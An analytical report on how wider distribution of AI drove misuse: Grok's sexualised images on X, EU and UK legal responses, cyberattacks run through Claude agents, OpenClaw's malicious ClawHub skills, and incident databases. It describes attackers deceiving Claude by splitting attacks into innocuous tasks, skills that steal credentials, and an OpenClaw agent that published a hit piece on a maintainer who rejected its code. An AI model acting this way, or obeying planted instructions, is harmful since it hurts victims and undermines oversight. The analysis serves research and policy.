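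These limits had gaps. Grok began to ignore most requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the block did not cover Grok's separate app and website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com in June. By then people were openly sharing guides to getting around the restrictions. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had told investors that Grok's legal risks came to more than €460 million.

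### Counting the images

The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk sued unsuccessfully in 2023 over its research on X. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January. The centre counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Its AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 images, or 65% of the sample, as sexualised. A table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* includes the resulting estimate of 3,002,712 such images across X.

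The centre also found 101 sexualised images in the sample that were likely to show children, which scales up to 23,338. This estimate is much less precise than the total of 3 million because it depends on so few images. The standard error of a share *p* in a random sample of *n* images is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here *p* is 101/20,000, or 0.505%, and the standard error is about 0.05 percentage points. A 95% range of about two standard errors either way runs from 0.41% to 0.60%, or **roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images**. The same calculation moves the total of 3 million by only about 31,000 in either direction. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* of "at least" 23,000 images of child abuse, which treats the middle of the range as its minimum. The centre's category also includes swimwear, so some of the images may not meet the legal definition of abuse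 material.

Two other groups made their own counts, using somewhat different definitions. Conger and her co-authors used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used Google's Gemini model to describe the people in 20,000 images and checked 100 by hand.

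| Who counted | Images examined | Dates of those images | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised, showing men, women or children |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised images of women |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |

The results agree more closely than they first appear to. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, so about 43% of all the images showed women dressed that way (0.53 × 0.81), close to the Times figure of 41%. But all three counts relied on AI to classify most of the images, so they could share some mistakes.

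The two analyses agree less closely on images of children. Gemini classified 2% of Bouchaud's images as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample. That is less than a third of the centre's 0.5%, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. The dates only partly overlap, the definitions differ, and nobody can reliably tell from a generated picture whether the person is 17 or 19. The true number could therefore lie outside the 19,000 to 28,000 range, which accounts only for sampling error.

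The centre classified images by what they depicted and did not determine whether anyone had consented, so some may be pictures that users requested of themselves. *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, nevertheless describes all 3 million images as non-consensual.

Bouchaud offers indirect evidence that many of the images were made without consent. Of the 50,000 posts he collected that mentioned Grok, 95.3% were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies, the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. But these figures include people asking Grok ordinary questions, and the author of a post may not be the person in its photograph, so we can't use them to calculate the share of images made without consent.

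### What changed for the user and the victim

Users of X didn't have to train a model on the victim's pictures. Grok needed only one photograph, which was already on the screen, usually beside the name of the person who had posted it. The edit button removed another step, but people could still ask Grok for an edit in a reply, and none of the counts separates edits made with the button from those requested in replies.

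The requests were also public, so each one showed other users what to type. At least a quarter of the posts in Bouchaud's collection asked for images, but most of the rest did not, so people who used Grok to check a fact or settle an argument could come across the image requests without looking for them. Someone who wanted a "nudify" app usually had to know that such apps existed and find one. In one thread Bouchaud describes, a teenager posted a picture of herself with a harmless request. Other users replied by asking Grok to put her in an SS uniform or to sexualise her, and Grok complied.

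On X, the picture appeared under the victim's own post, where her friends, colleagues and followers could see it, whereas a victim of the 4chan board might never learn that a picture existed. "Immediately delete this," one woman wrote on 5 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports the centre's finding that removed images remained available to anyone with their direct address. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in the sample were still up on X.

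Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, took years to build its collection, which reached 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. By the Times estimate, Grok posted 43,000 sexualised images of women about every five hours. The two totals are not equivalent, because an explicit video will often do more damage than a picture of someone in a bikini.

Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the Times that earlier nudifying tools had never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. Ahmed campaigns against X, so he is not a neutral source, but the newspaper's separate count supports his point about scale.

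### Would better filters have prevented it?

Many people blame weak safeguards, with good reason. Vergnolle cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. OpenAI's early ban on uploading realistic faces to DALL·E 2 gave xAI an obvious precedent. A tester with one photograph and a one-sentence prompt could have found the problem in a minute. When X finally set Grok to refuse these requests, it refused most of them.

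Weak safeguards can't explain the timing of the surge, though, because Grok's safeguards had already failed in May 2025. Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted 311,762 images of every kind in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many. Nobody has published how many of the earlier images were sexualised, but even if all of them were, the 1.8 million sexualised images of women that followed would be almost six times as many.

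The earlier nine days include 29 and 30 December, when the new feature was already available, so the comparison is between the periods before and after Musk's post. The centre's total can be used to roughly separate the effect of the feature's launch from that of the post. It is 4.6 million images counted from 29 December, while the Times total is just over 4.4 million counted from two days later. If the two totals are comparable, Grok made between 100,000 and 200,000 images on those two days, which would be a third to two-thirds of the nine-day total before Musk's post. Use seems to have picked up as soon as the feature arrived, then to have grown several times more after Musk, who owns X, advertised it. A model's developer could hardly test for the effect of such a post, but a social network has plenty of experience with crazes started by famous users.

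X's first response provides some evidence that distribution affected how much people misused Grok. On 8 January, X limited image generation to paying users but did not change which images Grok would make for them. The number of images fell significantly, six days before the company announced the block on revealing clothing. The paywall may not explain the whole drop, since some users may have stopped because of the public outcry.

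Capability could also have played a part. A model that makes more convincing pictures will attract more requests, and outsiders can't check whether xAI improved the image model or relaxed its filters in the same weeks. But a competent user could already get Grok to undress someone in May, and the main documented changes in late December were a more convenient feature and a great deal of publicity.

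A working filter would have stopped most of these images at any level of use, and it was probably the cheapest remedy. But an assessor would have got the same result in May and in December by testing only what Grok could do. Also asking how many of X's users would see the feature, and how many would copy what they saw, would have given the assessor good reason to delay it.

This misuse was foreseeable, since the press had described it on the same platform months earlier. The problem seems to have been that nobody who could stop the launch was required, in practice, to act on this knowledge.

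### The European duty to assess a new feature

On paper, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess each year the serious risks that their services create and take steps to reduce them. They must also assess these risks before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Few legal rules come closer to requiring a forecast of what wider distribution will do, since this duty depends on a change in the service and can apply even when a platform adds an old model whose abilities are well known.

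On 26 January 2026 the Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, opened a case about Grok. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's physical and mental well-being. It is also checking whether X sent the Commission a report on Grok's features before deploying them, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). At the same time, the Commission widened an older case to cover X's plan to let Grok help choose which posts people see. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* lists the provisions X would have broken if the Commission proves its suspicions, including Article 34, which requires platforms to assess risks.

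Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports that X had produced and found that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk. In one, X acknowledged that offenders work hard to evade controls on child abuse material, yet classed the spread of such material on X as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok in the reports because it is either part of X's service or a closely related system.

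Her finding shows a weakness in the rule. The platform first decides which systems to include in its assessment and whether a new feature is critical, so a company that leaves something out may face no questions until the harm is public. The Commission can punish the omission afterwards, but that does little to help the people in the pictures.

By 3 December, more than ten months after opening the case, the Commission had not decided it, and CADE Project's *Commission expands DSA investigation into X to cover Grok integration* notes that the Commission set no public deadline. The Commission has acted on poor risk assessments in other cases. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) describes its fine against the shopping platform Temu. Temu's assessment relied on general information about online shopping and neglected the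 risks of its own service, including whether its recommendations promoted illegal products. In a preliminary finding about children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram, the Commission called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary". Both cases concern the quality of an assessment that a company had made, while in the Grok case the Commission must also settle when adding a chatbot to a social network requires an assessment.

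### Why British law treats Grok's app differently

The British regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act a week later. The act requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom's researchers used their own accounts in February and March to test how X and Grok behaved.

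In February Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate illegal images made with the standalone Grok chatbot. The act mainly covers material that users share with each other or find through search. A picture that a chatbot makes in a private conversation, without searching the web, generally falls outside the act. The exception is pornography, for which the service needs age checks. If a user asked the same model for the same picture on X and in the standalone chatbot, the rules on illegal content would therefore apply only on X.

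This makes some sense, because a picture posted under a woman's photograph usually harms her more than one that stays on somebody's phone. But a private picture can be shared elsewhere minutes later. A separate law, in force since 6 February 2026, makes it a crime to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, which puts the responsibility on the user.

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and on handling complaints about it. It had found that accounts without age checks could view some pornography on X, in circumstances unrelated to the Grok reports, and X had fixed the fault. Ofcom's page *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) lists no provisional findings against the company, and Ofcom promises another update before the end of the year.

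### The ban on nudification tools

European legislators also responded by adding a new prohibition to the EU's AI Act. It applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody may sell, deploy or use an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

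The ban can cover general-purpose tools as well as apps made to undress people. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as systems for detecting abuse, before they put an AI system on the EU market. A filter like the one xAI added in January would then be required before launch.

However, the definition may exclude much of what Grok posted. A picture of a colleague in a bikini does not show her intimate parts or any explicit act, and the researchers' counts of sexualised images include many such pictures. For those, the Digital Services Act may remain the more useful law, because it requires platforms to consider effects on gender-based violence and well-being even where a single image is legal.

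Enforcement has barely started. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. The ban had taken effect only the day before, so it was too soon to judge how well it would work. Oversight is a more lasting problem, because each country has to appoint an authority to carry it out. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for doing so. The authorities will also struggle to apply the ban to people who run downloaded image models on their own computers.

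The Commission is also looking at how people find these tools, and has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep nudification apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). Such apps also spread on X, independently of Grok. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, quotes an X post asking readers whether they have ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. His organisation, AlgorithmWatch, tried to study such material, but X blocked its research.

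## AI agents, from coding tools used in attacks to OpenClaw

Grok could show an altered picture to a large audience, but someone had to request each one. An AI agent needs far fewer requests because it can keep working on a task unattended. It may use the same model that answers questions in a chat window.

The agents Claude Code and OpenClaw caused harm in 2025 and 2026. Claude Code is a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, which can watch for abuse because it controls access to its Claude models. OpenClaw is a free program by a developer who had no AI model of his own. It runs on the user's computer and sends requests to whichever company's model the user chooses.

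### How a chat model becomes an agent

A chat model writes a reply and stops. To make an agent, a programmer puts the model inside another program, often called a harness, and gives it a list of tools, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email. The model replies with the name of a tool to use, the harness runs the tool and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or someone stops it. The model keeps nothing between sessions, so the harness saves notes in files and loads them when the next session starts. In bigger systems, one copy of the model divides the job among other copies.

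Turning a model into an agent changes what people can do with it, even though the model itself stays the same. Someone who asks a chatbot how to move a shop's records to new software gets instructions, which they must understand, carry out and correct when something breaks. With an agent, they can describe the result they want and check it afterwards. The same is true for a criminal who wants to steal the shop's records. An agent therefore raises two terms in the formula for expected harm, an unskilled person's chance of success and the number of attempts each person can make, even if the number of people with access to the model stays the same.

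### Three reports on attacks with Claude

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from government, healthcare, emergency and religious organisations, in a campaign that may have affected at least 17 victims in a month. Claude helped break into networks, chose which data to take, and analysed victims' finances to set the ransoms, which mostly ran from $75,000 to $500,000. Instead of encrypting the data, the criminal threatened to publish it. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a detection program for this kind of activity, which suggests that its existing programs did not cover it well.

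Another case in that report involved much more ordinary skills. North Korean workers used Claude to fraudulently get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, to raise money for the country's weapons programmes. In Anthropic's breakdown, 61% of their activity was building the parts of websites that visitors see, which tests for dangerous capabilities aren't designed to flag.

Anthropic discovered a more ambitious operation in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a way in, and a person then took two to ten minutes to review the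 findings and approve the attack. The operators had persuaded Claude that they were testing their clients' security, and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained.

The 80–90% figure measures how the group divided the work between Claude and people, not how much the group gained from Claude, because a well-funded state group could have hired people to do the same work. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

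Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then the Chinese group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, including people working alone. Some used PentAGI, a harness for such attacks that anyone can download. In most of the cyber operations, Claude carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it stole.

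| Operation | Targets | Claude's part | How Anthropic responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion (August 2025 report) | At least 17 organisations | Broke into networks, chose data, set ransoms | Banned accounts, began building new detection |
| Chinese state espionage (November 2025 report) | About 30 | 80–90% of tactical work | Banned accounts during a ten-day investigation |
| Russian espionage (September 2026 report) | More than 20 | Ran much of the operation, including rebuilding tools that security software had recognised | Disrupted the activity |
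| Affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group (September 2026 report) | Many companies, including a supplier with about 200 affected customers | Nearly all the work in the supplier case | Banned accounts, alerted victims and authorities |
| Chinese-speaking group with two undergraduates (September 2026 report) | About 50 | Searched for unknown security flaws around the clock | Banned accounts, added monitoring |
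| French-speaking political activist (September 2026 report) | 42, at least 14 of them breached | Helped write the tools and ran parts of the attacks | Disrupted the activity |

Bans cut the attackers off from Claude, often after they had stolen a great deal. Bans also work less well against people who use somebody else's account. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer, so the traffic appeared to come from legitimate users. When Anthropic banned one pool of fraudulent accounts belonging to Alibaba, the Chinese company quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

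None of the cyber operations in the September report depended on a technique new to defenders. According to Anthropic, attacks became cheaper while the possible payoff stayed about the same. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 5% chance of earning $4,000, so it is worth $200 on average. A skilled criminal would not spend two days on it. But if an agent can do the work for $20 of computing, the attack becomes profitable, and so do thousands like it.

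Propaganda had also become easy to produce, which had been OpenAI's main fear about GPT-2, but finding an audience was still hard. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and hardly anyone appeared to react to them. Among the nine influence operations that Anthropic describes, the widest genuine reach came through state media, including FM and shortwave radio. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare daily material for a radio station that already had listeners.

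Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and it decides which cases to publish. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from 16 November, also covers Google's Gemini and tools from other companies. It describes the same move from simple prompting to autonomous systems with several agents, so the trend is less likely to be peculiar to Claude. CyberScoop probably overstated the September findings when it summarised them as the end of state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. Several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step, and a state can still give its hackers time, money and protection from arrest.

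### Why Anthropic's strongest models were missing

The attackers in the September report used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which were easier to get than its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos-class models. Only one case of misuse in the report, which was illicit copying, involved those more capable models. Mythos 5 is available only to selected organisations, while Fable 5 is a public version of the same model with more safeguards.

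This fits the claim that new uses tend to come from wider access to existing abilities. Serious attackers did a lot of damage without the world's best model, using models available to any customer or anyone with a customer's stolen key. But Fable and Mythos could be absent for several other reasons.

Timing is the simplest explanation for Fable 5's absence from the September report. The model became available to the public on 9 June 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), so it was public for at most 84 of the 274 days from the start of December to the end of August. If it handled a tenth of Claude's traffic from then on, and attackers chose models the way everyone else did, it would account for about 3% of misuse over the whole period (84/274 × 0.1). The report describes about 15 cyber and influence operations, and the chance that none of them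 would involve Fable is about 63% (0.97^15). The traffic share is a guess, but the calculation shows that Fable could easily have been missing even with no special protection.

Fable also cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that subscribers could use it at no extra charge only until 22 June, after which Anthropic planned to require separate credits. A high price would deter some attackers, though presumably not those who were spending other people's money. Price is also part of distribution, so this explanation supports the claim more than it weakens it.

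Stronger safeguards are a real alternative. Constellation Research reports that Fable passes sensitive questions about cybersecurity to the weaker Opus 4.8. This also complicates the count, because an attack attempted through Fable might be recorded as misuse of Opus. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data from these models for 30 days to help deal with malicious activity.

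The best evidence that the safeguards worked comes from Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities by training its own model on Fable's answers. Anthropic reports that Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempt. Zhipu's employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, expressly because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Copying a model takes a huge number of requests, which makes it easier to notice than a single break-in, so the safeguards may work less well against an ordinary criminal. Still, in this case the developer protected its most capable model, and the misuse moved to models that were easier to exploit.

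Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or novel, and says that they "aren't typical misuse". An attack using Fable would have been the first, so these criteria would normally favour including it. The company also states that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. That statement goes beyond the published cases but covers only what Anthropic detected, and the company has a commercial interest in reporting no misuse of its flagship model.

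A later report may help distinguish between these explanations. On 1 September 2026, just after the period ended, Anthropic made its safeguards less intrusive. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see about 60% fewer interventions per session on cybersecurity. If misuse of the strongest models stays rare as more people use them for longer, timing will be a less convincing explanation. For now, the finding shows that older models were good enough for serious attacks, but attackers might still do more damage with Mythos if they could get it.

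### OpenClaw, an agent with no model of its own

OpenClaw let people send instructions to an AI agent through messaging apps they already used, such as WhatsApp and Discord. Peter Steinberger, who had spent 13 years building a company that formatted PDFs, released it in November 2025. He made the first version in an hour, according to *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026). Binns (2026) describes OpenClaw as a weekend project by a single developer. It went through several names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot.

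The project became popular after a post on the technology site Hacker News in late January 2026. Willison noted that less than three months after its first version appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. A company that had paid $70 million for the address AI.com advertised during the Super Bowl and promised a version for people with no technical skills. At first, visitors to the site could do little except reserve a name. Tencent and other Chinese companies announced services based on OpenClaw. In March, Chinese authorities restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies.

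People used OpenClaw to manage calendars, summarise emails and send reminders, according to *Agents Unleashed*. Freelancers and small businesses used it to look for customers and check websites. Many of these jobs are dull and time-consuming, and a sole trader usually can't afford an assistant to do them. GitHub stars indicate interest in the software but are weak evidence of how much time it saved.

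To be useful, the agent needs access to a person's messages, files and accounts. Anyone who can influence the agent may get the same access. Some of the criminals in Anthropic's September report tricked OpenClaw agents into giving up valuable data, so installing the assistant had made its users targets.

### Malicious add-ons

Users can extend OpenClaw with skills, which are add-ons that consist mainly of written instructions. When someone loads a skill, the model reads its text, which affects what the agent does, as *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) explains. People share skills on a public marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026, all they needed to publish one there was a single file of instructions and a GitHub account at least a week old.

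Attackers uploaded skills that stole passwords, API keys and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. One skill looked like a weather assistant. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it first audited, or about 12%. Another, Bitdefender, later found at least 824 among more than 10,700, or roughly 8%. The count rose partly because researchers examined more skills, while the share that was malicious fell.

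*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports at least 1,184 malicious skills from 12 accounts, one of which published 677. *ASTELD* attributes 354 to the most active attacker, so the details are unsettled, but a few people clearly published most of the malicious skills. They gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills and inflated the download counts and ratings. This old kind of fraud needed no advance in AI. It worked because the marketplace let strangers put instructions into thousands of agents that had access to private accounts.

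The marketplace then grew faster than people could check it. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 33,399 skills in March and 65,175 in June, 91 days later. About 78% of the June skills had neither a star nor a comment. Of those the researchers could read, 85% contained text that matched patterns for sensitive powers, such as running commands or using passwords. Many harmless skills need such powers, so the 85% figure measures how much there was to review, not how much was dangerous.

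ClawHub used three automatic scanners, and they disagreed on 38% of the skills all three had checked. To find out which was right, two security specialists examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and marked those that deserved human review. The best scanner had flagged about 61% of these and the worst about 22%, after adjusting for how the sample was chosen. The sample came from 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so these rates may not hold for the whole marketplace. The boom had passed its peak by early summer, but tens of thousands of barely reviewed skills remained available.

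### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a free charting program with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. Shambaugh wrote in a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) that the project had been struggling with poor contributions from coding agents and required a human who understood the code to be involved. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). It later apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*.

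The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their statement in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator said they had set up the agent as a social experiment to contribute to scientific software, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. They mostly sent the agent messages of five to ten words. When it reported a comment on its work, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They left it running for six days after the attack.

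The agent's personality file contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down, and not to be an "asshole". Shambaugh found no sign of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get around a model's safeguards. He puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human was only pretending to be an agent. These are one victim's estimates, based partly on a statement that nobody can verify, but he examined the evidence closely. For instance, the agent had been active for 59 hours without a long break, and it produced long posts faster than a person could have written them.

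If the explanation Shambaugh favours is right, this was not misuse in the strict sense, because nobody meant to harm him. He argues that the difference matters little to potential victims, since anyone could now set up an agent to harass people on purpose. He seems right about the danger. Language models could already write a nasty article about a named person years earlier, but a person had to decide to have one written, ask for it and post it. Here the operator left all three steps to the agent and stopped monitoring it.

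### Whose assessment should have covered OpenClaw?

Steinberger released OpenClaw, so no model company had a launch at which to assess it. He had no safety team, and at launch the project had hardly any users. By the time it had enough users for misuse to be a concern, it was already public, and anyone could copy and change the code.

The companies whose models did the work still had some responsibility. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. But one of those models presumably wrote the attack on Shambaugh, and its developer could have tested beforehand whether the model would write one when a stranger rejected its work. Developers can also sometimes tell which harness a request comes from. Anthropic noticed, for example, that many of the sessions the Chinese company Xiaomi copied had run through OpenClaw.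 A sudden rise in traffic from a new harness would be a good reason to retest existing models in it, much as Kenya's central bank examined M-Pesa more closely once Safaricom planned to offer it nationwide.

A model developer cannot easily check add-ons, however, because it does not run the marketplace. ClawHub could have required more from new publishers and had a person review any skill that asked for passwords before releasing it. These checks would have slowed growth and annoyed honest contributors, but they would have taken much less work than reviewing 65,000 skills afterwards.

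OpenClaw's developers controlled the default settings, such as whether an agent must ask before it publishes anything. A stricter default might not have protected Shambaugh, because the operator of the agent that attacked him had told it not to ask, but it would help users who never change the settings. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, made the agent easier to install but not correspondingly safer for beginners, since it still did not automatically isolate untrusted code from the rest of the computer.

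The operator is most directly responsible for MJ Rathbun, having let it publish and then ignored it. But relying on operators means relying on hundreds of thousands of strangers, some of whom don't know what they have installed. The model developers and the OpenClaw project could each have caught part of the problem, and each could reasonably believe the rest was someone else's job.

### Did agents spread because models improved?

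Agents became useful largely because models got better, which is a serious objection to treating them as a change in distribution. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from errors, it will finish a 50-step task 8% of the time (0.95^50). At 99% per step, it will finish 61% of the time (0.99^50). Real agents can notice some mistakes and try again, but small differences in reliability still have large effects on long tasks. A harness that was hardly worth installing with one model can become valuable with the next, and millions of people may then start using it, in which case greater capability would have caused the wider distribution.

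The attacks on companies fit this account fairly well. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese group's software relied on "integration rather than novel capabilities", and most of the tools it connected were free and familiar. But the model coordinating them had to keep track of a complicated job over several days, and in 2025 it was still hindering the work by making things up. By Anthropic's account, some of the campaigns that one person or a few people ran in 2026 would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Better models probably explain a good part of that change, along with harnesses that anyone could download.

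OpenClaw's sudden growth is harder to explain by capability alone. A competent programmer could already have connected a model to WhatsApp, and Steinberger did it in an hour. The software was then public for about two months before it grew quickly. A popular post and the publicity around it are a more likely cause than the improvements to models and the software during those weeks. The thefts through ClawHub depended even less on better models, because an agent only had to follow instructions that a stranger had written.

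An assessor could measure the effects of the model and the harness separately by giving novices the same harmless tasks with an older and a newer model, each in an older and a newer harness. If the older model does much better in the newer harness, its original assessment is out of date, even though the model hasn't changed.

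## What AI incident databases show and cannot show

Cases such as Grok and OpenClaw are well known largely because they surprised people or did a lot of harm, so they cannot show how often wider access to an existing ability leads to new uses. Incident databases are public collections of reported harms involving AI. They offer a much larger sample, and nobody selected the cases to support a claim about distribution. But the databases depend mostly on news reports, which limits what we can learn by counting entries.

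### How the two main databases work

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a harm or near harm involving an AI system. They group reports about the same event into one numbered incident, and the numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, so the database depends heavily on what a fairly small group of people happen to read.

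The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses language models to automatically sort groups of news articles into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. In spring 2026 the monitor held 14,530 entries (9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards), and by early December it held about 19,565.

Many of these entries describe no harm. Of 17 entries from the first two days of December, nine were hazards. In one, Elon Musk warned that AI might cause human extinction, and in another the Greek prime minister warned students about deepfakes.

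The monitor can also count one event several times, because it may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate events. It added an entry on Grok's sexualised images in January and another in December, after New Mexico sued over images of that kind.

### Most reported misuse took little skill

In *Generative AI Misuse*, an early study of reported cases, a team at Google (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) collected 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024, using their own searches and a tool that monitors social media, blogs and news sites. Two team members read each report to identify the tactics. Ten tactics used the normal capabilities of AI systems.

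| Tactic | What people did | Times recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Posed as a real person, for example with a cloned voice | 55 |
| Scaling and amplification | Automated work or spread material in bulk | 34 |
| Sockpuppeting | Ran accounts for people who did not exist | 31 |
| Falsification | Made fake evidence, such as pictures of events that never happened | 29 |
| Non-consensual intimate images | Made sexual images of real adults | 22 |
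| Appropriated likeness | Altered or reused a real person's appearance | 20 |
| Infringement of intellectual property | Used someone's work without permission | 11 |
| Child sexual abuse material | Made sexual images of children | 9 |
| Targeting and personalisation | Tailored attacks to particular people | 5 |
| Counterfeiting | Passed off an imitation of a work or brand as real | 3 |

The counts add up to more than 191 because some cases involved several tactics. Other tactics were attacks on the AI systems themselves, such as getting a model to ignore its safeguards, but nearly all of those cases were demonstrations by researchers.

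Most of the misuse relied on easily available AI capabilities and took very little technical skill. The most common aims were to influence public opinion (27%), make money from products or services (21%) and commit fraud (18%). Some uses did not clearly break AI companies' rules, so a test for forbidden uses might not have flagged them. Two activist groups, for example, recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to press Congress for action on guns.

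These findings fit the claim about distribution, since impersonation, forgery and fake grassroots campaigns are much older than generative AI. But an easily available ability can also be new. Impersonators mostly used generated audio and video, and in one case a finance worker sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with fake colleagues. Even skilled criminals would probably have struggled to fake that call a few years earlier. The study does not distinguish old abilities that became easily available from new ones that were easily available from the start.

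### What went wrong in 1,331 incidents involving children

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. They took 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 47 from the AI Incident Database and 141 from a third collection, AIAAIC. Two researchers assigned each incident one main cause and settled disagreements by discussion.

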